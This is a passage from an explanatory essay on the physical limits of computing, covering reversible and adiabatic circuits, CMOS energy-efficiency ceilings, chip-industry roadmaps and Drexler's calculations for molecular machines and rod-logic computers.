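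The estimate also assumes that the acceleration stays as it is. If it grows stronger, the limit is much tighter. The estimate further assumes that processing each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, which need not be true of a computer that avoids erasing bits. Krauss and Starkman considered this possibility in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, and found a mathematical solution in which finite energy supports infinitely many computations. They doubted that living beings could use it, since anyone with a finite memory must eventually erase something to make room.

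Neither estimate restricts a forecast for the coming century. Computers would reach Landauer's limit much sooner. A laptop that performed 10^10 operations a second in 2000 and doubled its speed every two years would reach about 10^25 by 2100, well within Lloyd's bound. If each operation erased only one bit, the laptop would give off at least 29 kilowatts of heat at room temperature, about as much as a dozen electric kettles. A computer that fast would have to be much larger or avoid erasing most of its bits.

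### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered whether a computer could avoid the limit by never deleting anything. He concluded that this would not work, because the computer would have to keep a record of every step and the record would soon fill its memory.

His colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, keeping all the intermediate results, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backward, which Bennett called uncomputation. This undoes each step and returns the working memory to its original state, leaving only the input and the answer.

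This works only if each step is reversible, and many ordinary logic gates are not. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so nobody can run the gate backward.

A Toffoli gate solves this with three inputs, X, Y and Z, and three outputs. X and Y pass through unchanged, and Z flips only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, the third output is X AND Y, and the original inputs are still there. Applying the gate a second time restores Z. Lloyd shows that the same gate can also perform NOT and copy a bit, which together with AND is enough to build any logic circuit.

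Suppose an ordinary program erases a billion bits while computing a 64-bit answer. A reversible version would need to erase only those 64 bits, and only once the answer is no longer needed. The minimum heat it must release would be about 16 million times lower.

Uncomputation takes about twice as long as the original calculation, and intermediate results take up memory until the computer undoes them. Quanta Magazine reports that Bennett and others later found better compromises between time and memory. A reversible computer must also correct errors, and Lloyd notes that removing each one dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. If one operation in a billion fails, the minimum average dissipation per operation is therefore a billionth of Landauer's limit. Errors are ruinous for the ultimate laptop because it performs so many operations in so little space, but correcting them would use relatively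 little energy in a cooler, slower machine.

### How adiabatic circuits recover energy

Besides avoiding Landauer's limit, reversible logic lets a chip recycle the electricity it uses to represent bits. This makes it relevant even to present chips, which use far more energy per operation than the limit requires.

A conventional circuit stores a 1 by connecting a small capacitance C to a supply at a fixed voltage V. Charge rushes in, and the wires and transistors lose ½CV² as heat while the capacitance stores another ½CV². To return to 0, the circuit connects the capacitance to ground and loses the stored energy as well. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage across the transistor is always small. If R is the resistance and the ramp takes a time t much longer than RC, the loss is only about

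(RC/t)CV².

When the supply voltage falls just as gradually, most of the stored energy flows back into the supply. If each ramp lasts twenty times RC, a full cycle loses about a tenth as much energy as a conventional one.

The charge can flow back only if the circuit opens the right path, which depends on whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the circuit has already overwritten the data it used to calculate the bit, it cannot open that path without risking a sudden discharge. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing adiabatic circuits, concludes that losing information in such a circuit dissipates as much energy as switching a transistor, which is far more than Landauer's minimum. Designers therefore need reversible logic to recycle energy even in chips that operate far above Landauer's limit.

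The main drawback of reversible computing is that it is slower. According to the science site FirstPrinciples, Hannah Earley of the British company Vaire Computing says that running the clock at half speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. Each operation takes half the energy, and the chip performs half as many per second. Two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power. By the same arithmetic, doing that work with a tenth of the power takes ten chips, so the method saves money only where electricity and cooling cost more than the extra hardware. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and temporary bits. Transistors leak current however slowly they switch, so below a certain speed, slowing down further wastes energy.

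AI is a promising use for adiabatic circuits because its calculations divide easily among many chips. *RENESIS* likewise recommends them for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy.

### What reversible hardware has achieved

Engineers have been building adiabatic chips since the 1990s. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that made test chips with ordinary transistors. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercially useful product. He describes an "infinite loop" in which each new programme wins funding, reaches the same milestone as the last and stops.

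DeBenedictis attributes the energy loss more to the power supply than to the logic. Between cycles, most designs store the energy in an inductor, a coil that holds it in a magnetic field. An inductor with a quality factor of Q loses about 2π/Q of its energy in each cycle, so one with a Q of 60 loses about a tenth. However good the logic is, a chip with that inductor cannot save more than about nine-tenths of its energy.

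The most advanced reversible chip so far is Vaire's Ice River. Vaire made it with a 22-nanometre process and limited its logic to adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a line), according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*. The energy-recycling supply is on the chip itself. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, says that a conventional circuit would use 1.41 times as much energy as the adder at 500 megahertz. That is a saving of 29%, which agrees with the Science News figure.

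A 30% energy saving equals about half a doubling of efficiency. If the efficiency of graphics chips doubles every three to four years, as in the 2019 analysis by Sun and colleagues, ordinary progress would produce the same saving in two years or less. Ice River matters mainly because it recovered more energy than its own power supply wasted. DeBenedictis, who does not work for Vaire, told Science News that the company is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it but still has a challenge ahead.

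DeBenedictis himself proposes storing the energy in superconducting inductors, which have almost no resistance and fit more energy into a small area. He calculates that a single layer of these inductors could supply a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin, while a reversible version of Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip, would need hundreds of layers. Nobody has built either reversible chip.

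Experimenters have also made superconducting circuits that lose less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation at 4 kelvin. Markov, citing a 2011 paper, warns that they apparently do not scale to large sizes. The circuits support the theory that Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible logic, although a commercial machine would also need energy for refrigeration.

### Which limits have fallen

Markov's review shows that how a limit fails often depends on how it was derived. Besides the limits on printing circuits with light, he discusses a limit on the insulating layer inside a transistor, which could not get any thinner without leaking too much current. That limit assumed a flat transistor. In a fin-shaped transistor, the gate surrounds the channel and controls the current better, so the layer could be thicker again.

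In 1995 the Intel engineer Mark Bohr argued that wires would hold chips back more than transistors would, because a thinner wire has more resistance and a taller or wider one interferes more with its neighbours. Chip makers responded by no longer making all wires alike. In 2000 a typical chip had four layers of equally spaced wires. By the time Markov wrote, chips had up to sixteen layers, with dense, thin wires for short distances and thick, fast ones for long distances.

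This allowed progress to continue, but wires still get slower relative to transistors with each generation. Markov reports that 50–80% of the gates in fast chips only boost signals travelling along wires. Wires and these boosters use 30–60% of a chip's energy, so he expected little benefit from reversible logic in conventional chips. Adiabatic charging could weaken that objection, since a recycling power supply can recover energy from wires as well as from transistors.

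Some limits on computing come from mathematics and would apply even to a perfect machine. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The most important conjectured limit is P ≠ NP, which implies that no method can solve certain problems in a reasonable number of steps, even though a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Finding the shortest route through thousands of cities on a map is one of these problems, but if a nearly shortest route is good enough, efficient methods can find one.

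The limits that have held rest on few assumptions that could be changed. Nobody has sent a signal faster than light, erased random bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy per bit on average, or built a device smaller than an atom. Computers can avoid most erasure, so Landauer's limit is a hard limit only on computing that erases bits, though it remains a practical limit on computing as a whole.

### What quantum computers change

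Quantum computers can solve certain problems in fewer steps than ordinary computers. When an ordinary computer factors a large number by the standard methods, the steps required grow faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, while on a quantum computer they grow only as a fixed power. A quantum computer can search an unsorted list of a trillion items in about a million steps, while an ordinary computer may need up to a trillion. Quantum computers should also be good at simulating molecules, which themselves obey quantum mechanics.

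Quantum computers offer no such advantage for many other tasks. Markov notes that they are no faster at sorting and that they do not overturn P ≠ NP. A search that takes 2^100 steps on an ordinary computer takes about 2^50 on a quantum computer, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Quantum computers face the same physical limits as classical ones. Margolus and Levitin derived their bound on how fast a system can operate with a given amount of energy from quantum mechanics, so it applies to quantum computers directly. Lloyd points out that the small quantum computers of 2000 already flipped their bits as fast as the bound allows for the energy they used. They were slow because they used very little energy to do this, and nearly all the rest was in the mass of their atoms. Signals between qubits cannot travel faster than light, and reading out n qubits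 gives at most n ordinary bits.

Quantum logic is reversible until somebody measures the result, so in principle it avoids Landauer's limit. In practice, a quantum computer has to correct errors continually by measuring and resetting extra qubits, which releases heat each time. In 2014 Markov judged quantum computers energy-inefficient once the whole system is included, and thought the overhead of correcting errors cancelled their advantages. Better qubits could overcome this practical limit.

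Even with perfect qubits, a quantum computer speeds up only the parts of a program that have a faster quantum algorithm, just as extra cores speed up only the work that can be divided among them.

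## How much room is left in chips

The CMOS transistors in present chips will run out of room for improvement long before computing reaches the limits set by physical law. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much room is left by adding up the least energy a CMOS chip could use for one arithmetic operation. Energy is a useful measure because heat already limits how fast chips run.

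### Energy lost in switching, wires and leakage

A chip uses energy to switch its transistors and to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues write the energy for one operation as

E = QN + CLNV².

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of wire that each switch charges, and V is the voltage.

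The estimate of Q starts from Landauer's limit. A transistor that stored a bit with only that much energy would often lose it to random thermal motion, so the estimate uses a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the limit.

N depends on the circuit's design. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, which gives a minimum N of 30. Real chips need many more transistors to fetch data and control the calculation. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. Ho and colleagues use values of N up to 3,000.

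Wires are harder to improve. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, and better insulating materials are often too brittle to survive manufacturing, so Ho and colleagues allow for at most a tenfold improvement. They estimate that each switch in an H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between gates in the most advanced processes. If that ratio holds as transistors shrink, the length could fall to between 190 and 12.5 nanometres. They expect the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1. Because the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, the wires would use 36 times as much energy at 0.6 volts as at 0.1.

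With every quantity at the middle of its range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so even a transistor that used no energy to switch would cut the total only by half.

Leakage matters much less. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older flat ones, they would waste 520 watts, not far below the 700 watts the whole chip is designed to use. Measurements of fin-shaped transistors imply a total of about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of the final sum. This is safe at present voltages but doubtful at the lowest voltages they consider, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak more. Some research they cite finds that circuits are most efficient at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the extra leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

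Ho and colleagues combined the ranges by repeatedly drawing random values from each. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, but on 16-bit numbers. A simple multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about sixteen times as many gates, so Ho and colleagues divided their result by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

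Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times, which is roughly one standard deviation either way. If their distribution is close to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the limit has about a one-in-three chance of lying outside that range. The conversion between number formats is also uncertain. If energy grew in proportion to the length of the numbers rather than its square, as it might when moving data takes more energy than calculating, the same 4-bit limit would allow an 840-fold improvement.

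The limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall from $33,000 to $3,000, making computing eleven times cheaper. A 207-fold gain in efficiency would raise the maximum reduction to about 2,300 times, or about eleven doublings of computing per dollar, unless electricity also gets cheaper.

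### From Landauer's limit to a ceiling for chips

Ho and colleagues left out several technologies that might replace ordinary CMOS, including reversible circuits, signals carried by light, chips that calculate inside their memory, and carbon nanotubes. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates a higher ceiling that does not depend on the type of transistor.

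An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and produces one, so it erases about 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. Landauer's limit permits about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule at room temperature, so the ceiling is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13. The gap is a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

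Ten erasures per operation is very low for a conventional circuit. A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and dozens of adders, and ordinary logic overwrites all their outputs with each new calculation. Reaching ten would require reversible logic inside each operation. A hundred erasures would be more realistic for ordinary gates and would lower the ceiling by one order of magnitude. Ho and colleagues think storing bits reliably will likely take ten to a hundred times Landauer's limit, which would lower the ceiling by another one or two orders. That leaves 3.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude for computers that erase their intermediate results. Computers that avoid erasure altogether could exceed Forethought's ceiling.

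### Years left at the present pace

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for energy efficiency, both for computers since 2000 and for recent GPUs. Sun and colleagues found a doubling time of three to four years. At one doubling every three years, a 207-fold improvement takes 7.7 doublings, or 23 years. An improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude takes 21.6 doublings, or 65 years.

| Room for improvement | Doubling every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
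|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times (low CMOS estimate) | 11 years | 17 years | 23 years |
| 207 times (central CMOS estimate) | 15 years | 23 years | 31 years |
| 1,000 times (high CMOS estimate) | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude (Landauer, with ordinary gates and reliable bits) | 27 years | 40 years | 53 years |
| 6.5 orders of magnitude (Forethought's Landauer ceiling) | 43 years | 65 years | 86 years |

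Every entry is less than a century. Progress at the three-year pace would reach the central CMOS ceiling in about 2045, counting from the H100's release in 2022, and Forethought's ceiling in about 2090, counting from 2025.

Progress since 2022 has not changed the first date much. For 8-bit numbers, the CMOS ceiling is about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 120 times Forethought's figure for chips in 2025. That leaves 6.9 doublings, or 21 years, which again gives a date in the mid-2040s. Forethought's figure is a round number, so the agreement is only approximate.

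Growth usually slows as it nears a ceiling, so chips would probably come close to their limit later than these dates suggest.

### What chip makers plan

Chip makers' plans cover the next ten to fifteen years. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, should raise density by about 20%. TSMC (2025) promised that it would run up to 15% faster than the company's 2-nanometre process, N2, at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. By July 2026 the company put the power saving at 25–30%, according to *TSMC A14 Chips Mass Production by 2028* (2026). The process seems to be on schedule. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports that TSMC has released a nearly final design kit to its customers.

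A power saving of 25–30% means 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per joule. N2 entered production in 2025, so A14 delivers that gain in three years, a rate that doubles efficiency every six to seven years. At that rate alone, a 207-fold improvement would take 45 to 55 years. To double efficiency every three years, chip designers would therefore have to get about half of the improvement from better circuits, packaging and number formats.

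The steps after A14 are small. According to TSMC (2026), two variants will follow in 2029. A13 will reduce chip area by 6%, and A12 will deliver power through the back of the chip. In present chips, power enters from the front and may pass through fifteen or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. Moving the power lines to the back wastes less energy and frees space at the front for signals.

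The longest public roadmap comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip processes with the major manufacturers. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains its key dimensions. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks that each perform a function such as AND. The key dimensions are the cell's height and the spacing between neighbouring gates, which largely determines the cell's width. The table combines those figures with the dates in TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column multiplies spacing by height.

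| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Area compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

If manufacturers meet every date, density will rise about 3.2-fold in twelve years, which means doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years would give a 64-fold rise. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells, because the gate spacing stays at 42 nanometres from about 2030 to 2036. That spacing has to fit a gate, an electrical contact and the insulation between them, and none of these can get much thinner without leaking current or adding resistance.

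The names of the generations give a very different impression. If they were real lengths, density would rise 44-fold between N2 (2 nm) and A3 (3 ångströms, or 0.3 nm). But 0.3 nm is less than the 0.5 nm repeating unit of a silicon crystal. Each name is about 0.7 times the one before, because shrinking a transistor's dimensions by that factor used to halve its area. Companies kept the sequence going after they began to improve chips in other ways, such as changing the shape of the transistor.

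The roadmap is also a reason to doubt that all of the 207-fold improvement is within reach. Ho and colleagues took 190 nanometres as the longest plausible wire length per switch, based on an earlier industry forecast that gate spacing would reach 38 nanometres by 2037. imec's figure for 2038 is almost the same. If wires keep their present capacitance, the voltage falls only to 0.6 volts, and an operation switches 300 transistors (the middle of the estimated range), the energy lost in wires alone would limit chips to about eleven times the H100's efficiency. If shorter cells also reduced wire length in proportion to the square root of cell area, the limit would be about sixteen times. The rest of the 207-fold gain depends mainly on much lower voltages and on insulators that nobody yet knows how to use in production.

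### Why memory shrinks slowly

Much of a modern processor is SRAM, fast memory that sits beside the logic. An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two let the chip read or change it. The cell works only if its transistors are closely matched, and random differences between them grow as they shrink. A chip contains hundreds of millions of these cells, so designers must make them large enough that even those with very unlikely mismatches work.

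Logic cells have also shrunk because designers found ways to run fewer wires across them. SRAM memory cells left much less room for such savings because designers had packed them tightly from the start. 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese preview of a TSMC conference paper, gives the area of an A14 memory cell as just under 0.017 square micrometres. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* reports that the cell is over 19% smaller than an earlier one, which implies that the earlier cell was about 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC's "5 nm" chips of 2020 already had cells of that size, so memory cells will have shrunk by only about a fifth in eight years.

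Chip makers can get around this by moving memory off the processor. In imec's roadmap, more of the memory moves into the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects the chips in a package. imec expects memory density there to rise from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by about 2041. Shorter connections between memory and logic also save energy. These savings bring real chips closer to the CMOS ceiling but do not raise it, because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits when they estimated it.

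### Stacked transistors and new materials

CMOS logic pairs two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports that stacking shrank logic circuits by 30–50% in Intel's experiments.

These stacks are hard to make because manufacturers must connect the lower transistor without damaging the upper one. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that the share of lower transistors that survived the process rose from 45% to 85%, and that they carried five times as much current as before. That is rapid progress, but TSMC has built a CFET test circuit with about a thousand transistors, while a commercial chip needs billions with almost no failures.

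The expected arrival date for CFETs keeps moving. One older version of imec's roadmap put it in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*), and another put it around 2032 (Tom's Hardware, *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*). In mid-2026 imec expected them around 2033, but by November its chief executive was saying 2036 (凤凰网, *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, 2026). IBM is more optimistic and thinks it could produce its own stacked design within five years, but no company has given a firm production schedule.

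Whole layers of logic are easier to stack than individual transistors. The same report describes a Huawei phone processor that folds its logic into layers and so fits 53.5% more transistors per square millimetre. TSMC plans to offer A14 chips stacked on other A14 chips in 2029.

Heat is the main problem with stacking. A second layer doubles the number of transistors above each square millimetre but adds no surface for their heat to escape through. At N2's speed, a single layer of A14 would produce 10–16% less heat per square millimetre than N2, because its power saving slightly outweighs its higher density. Two layers would produce 70–80% more than N2. Stacking can keep density rising for a while, but without a matching gain in efficiency, designers would have to run the stack more slowly, leave parts of it idle or cool it better.

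New materials could make chips more efficient. A very short silicon transistor leaks because its gate cannot fully control the current, and a channel only a few atoms thick would give the gate better control. Wang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML and Imec push 2D transistors toward manufacturing*, reports that the three organisations made both n-type and p-type transistors from materials this thin on full-size wafers. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer*, adds that they used standard production tools and that 94% of the devices worked. At that failure rate, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would contain almost five billion faulty ones. The devices were also 50 nanometres apart, slightly further than the gates in N2. The experiment is good evidence that factories can handle the materials, but it does not yet show that the materials make better chips.

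### Better chips and more chips

Total computing power can keep growing after chips stop improving if people build more of them. Twice as many chips need twice as much electricity, so Forethought uses the available energy to estimate the limit on chip production.

By Forethought's figures, AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise about 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy the economy captures by a further 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

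The first factor of 100 requires no increase in the world's electricity supply, though it would leave less for other uses. The factor of 3,000 would require capturing more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would increase only 19-fold in a century and take about 270 years to increase 3,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues make a similar calculation for the world's current energy use, about 5 × 10^20 joules a year. If all of that energy powered chips at the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit, the chips could perform about 10^35 16-bit operations a year, roughly ten billion times as many as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

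If total AI computing doubled every two years, it would grow by 15 orders of magnitude in a century. Chips at the central CMOS ceiling, running on all the energy Forethought estimates the Earth could supply, would allow about 7.8 orders of magnitude of growth, enough for 52 years. With the same energy, chips at Forethought's Landauer ceiling would allow about 12, enough for 80 years. Continuing for the full century would require reversible computers or energy from space.

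## Calculations of what molecular machines could do

The CMOS ceiling does not apply to computers without transistors. *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 textbook on molecular machines, describes one that would compute with rods about a nanometre wide that slide past and block each other. Drexler calculated that it could perform 10^16 instructions per joule. AI chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule. Nobody can build Drexler's computer or the factory that would make it, and the evidence for both consists of calculations. Scientists disagree more about how much these calculations prove than about whether the arithmetic is correct.

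### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

The physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility of molecular machines in a 1959 lecture at the California Institute of Technology. According to *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, he asked why nobody could write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and imagined machines building smaller machines down to the scale of molecules. He expected the small machines to behave differently from large ones, predicting "new kinds of forces and new kinds of possibilities" at the atomic level (quoted in Kay and Leigh, *Rise of the Molecular Machines*, 2015). But the lecture contained no design for a machine that would put atoms together.

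In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that because cells already contain molecular machines made of protein, engineers who could design proteins could build machines of their own. The difficulty was that nobody could predict how a natural protein chain would fold. Drexler's answer, which Lewis highlights in introducing a reprint of the paper, was that designing a protein to fold in a chosen way is much easier than predicting how a natural one folds. An engineer can choose a chain whose folding is easy to predict, whereas natural proteins have to fold correctly but not in ways that are easy to predict.

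*Engines of Creation* (1986) added a second generation of machines. In the first chapter, "Engines of Construction", Drexler concedes that protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or get too hot. Engineers would therefore use them to build tougher machines. One of his examples of a second-generation machine is an enzyme-like device that grows a diamond fibre by adding carbon atoms layer by layer.

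Drexler set out the technical version in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and a year later in *Nanosystems*. The main design was now a factory, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes as a population of specialised devices that together make every part of the factory, though none can copy itself. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) calls the earlier approach, which used tiny assemblers that copy themselves, "needlessly complex and inefficient". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that *Nanosystems* also contains a design for a minimal assembler, so Drexler did not drop the earlier approach at once.

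### What exploratory engineering can establish

Drexler calls the method exploratory engineering. It uses known physical law to calculate what people could build with tools that do not yet exist. Unlike an ordinary engineer, who has to produce plans that a factory can follow and a product that can compete, an exploratory engineer only has to show that at least one design would work, and can leave wide safety margins. If the strength of a part is uncertain by a factor of two, the calculation uses the lower figure.

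These calculations give a lower bound on what is possible. A single overlooked difficulty can invalidate a lower bound, whereas practical difficulties could not invalidate Lloyd's upper bound for the one-kilogram laptop. For example, a bearing that is strong enough will still fail if its surfaces fuse together.

Drexler models his work on that of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed by calculation in 1903 that rockets could reach space. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. A committee of the US National Research Council made the same comparison when it reviewed Drexler's work in 2006, but it also compared the work to present-day studies of space elevators, which would hang from carbon nanotube cables and which nobody has built.

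Even a sound calculation of this kind gives no date and no route. Tsiolkovsky's reasoning was as correct in 1903 as in 1957, and what changed in between was that people learned to make engines, fuels and guidance systems. Supporters of Drexler's programme also accept that much remains to be shown. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* opens by conceding that engineers must overcome "a great many technical challenges" just to demonstrate feasibility. (Diamondoid materials are strong, diamond-like solids built mostly from carbon.)

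### How accurately a machine could place an atom

At room temperature every object vibrates, and a molecular machine can place atoms accurately only if its arm vibrates by much less than the distance between atoms. According to AccessScience, thermal vibration matters far more than quantum uncertainty for parts of this size, and a stiffer support reduces the vibration.

Treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness s is the force needed to push the tip sideways, divided by the distance the tip moves. Pushing it a distance x stores an energy of ½sx². A basic result of statistical physics is that thermal motion gives such a spring an average energy of ½kT, where kT is the same quantity as in Landauer's limit. The two are equal on average, so

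average x² = kT/s.

At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing this by a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a mean square displacement of 4.1 × 10^-22 square metres, so the typical displacement, its square root, is 0.020 nanometres.

Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart. When the arm aims at one atom, it ends up closer to a neighbour if it strays more than half that distance, or 0.125 nanometres, towards it. That is 6.1 times the typical displacement. The displacements follow a bell curve, so the probability of an error this large is about 4 × 10^-10, or one in 2.4 billion.

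| Stiffness | Typical displacement | Chance of straying closer to a particular neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 newton per metre | 0.064 nm | 1 in 38 |
| 5 newtons per metre | 0.029 nm | 1 in 140,000 |
| 10 newtons per metre | 0.020 nm | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 20 newtons per metre | 0.014 nm | 1 in 5 × 10^17 |

With a stiffness of 5, a part containing a million atoms would have about seven errors of this kind. With a stiffness of 10, only about one in 2,400 such parts would have any.

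Drexler's preference for diamond follows from these numbers. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 20 nanometres thick, fixed at one end, has a sideways stiffness of about 24 newtons per metre. Protein is typically several hundred times less stiff. If the same rod were 350 times less stiff, thermal motion would move its tip by about 0.25 nanometres, the distance to the next atom.

A real arm also has joints and a motor, which add some flexibility. If together they are as flexible as the rod, the stiffness halves to 12, which is still enough. The calculation therefore makes a good case that thermal vibration does not rule out placing atoms by machine. It does not show whether the atom would form the intended bond, or how to build the arm.

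### How fast a factory could copy itself

*Nanosystems* proposes production systems that make a one-kilogram object in under 10^4 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a simple estimate of the speed. If conveyors inside the factory carry molecules spaced 1 nanometre apart at 10 centimetres per second, a device on the line receives 100 million molecules a second. Drexler divides this by 100 to be cautious, which leaves a million operations a second.

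*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a single device placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build a gram of product. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so placing them individually at that rate in 10^4 seconds would take about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once.

That many devices could fit into a small factory if each one is light enough. Suppose a device, together with its share of the conveyors, motors and walls, contains a billion atoms, which in diamond would form a cube about 180 nanometres across. At a million atoms a second, the device handles its own mass in 1,000 seconds. The time is the same for one device or a quadrillion, so a factory of any size could produce its own mass in about 17 minutes. This agrees with Drexler's estimate that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds.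 In *Engines of Creation 2.0* he gives a more cautious estimate, that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products "in hours or less".

Small machines produce more for their weight than large ones because their parts have less far to travel. If a machine is made ten times smaller in every dimension and its parts keep moving at the same speed, it completes ten times as many cycles a second. Each cycle handles a thousandth as much material, but the machine also weighs a thousandth as much, so its output per unit of weight is ten times higher.

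Drexler's estimate assumes enough power and cooling. The chemist George Whitesides questioned whether a machine could manage the energy it would absorb and release at each step of construction. If placing each atom released one electronvolt as heat, a little over a quarter of the energy in a bond between two carbon atoms, making a kilogram of product would give off about 8 million joules. A one-kilogram factory copying itself in 1,000 seconds would then produce 8 kilowatts of heat, as much as several electric heaters. Taking 10,000 seconds instead would reduce this to 800 watts, so the heat limits the factory's speed but does not make the factory impossible.

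### Logic from sliding rods

In Drexler's mechanical computer, the position of a rod represents a bit. Rods cross at right angles and carry small knobs, so a rod in one position blocks the rod that crosses it and in the other lets it pass. To calculate, a drive mechanism pulls gently on a rod that several others cross, and that rod moves only if none of them blocks it. This operation is called NOR, and a designer can build any logic circuit from it.

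*Nanosystems* gives each gate a volume of about 10^-26 cubic metres, or 10 cubic nanometres. Each gate would switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds, which is slower than a modern transistor, but it would be smaller and use less energy. A gate of that volume would cover about 5 square nanometres, while the H100, with 80 billion transistors, has about 10,000 square nanometres of chip area per transistor.

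Each switch would lose less than 10^-21 joules, about a third of the Landauer limit at room temperature, so the design depends on reversible computing. At 10^16 instructions per joule, an instruction uses 10^-16 joules, enough for 100,000 such switches.

*Nanosystems* also proposes a compact system that performs 10^21 instructions a second. At 10^16 instructions a second per watt, it would use 100,000 watts, about as much as 140 H100 chips. *Nanosystems* calculates that a cooling system could remove that much heat from one cubic centimetre.

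Drexler chose rods because they are easier to model than electrons, and he expected molecular electronics to be faster. His result is therefore a lower bound, and it adds only moderately to a forecast for the century. If we count an instruction as one arithmetic operation, though the two are not the same, his computer is about 1,000 times as efficient as a 2025 AI chip. That gain is ten doublings, which would take thirty years at one doubling every three years.

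### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

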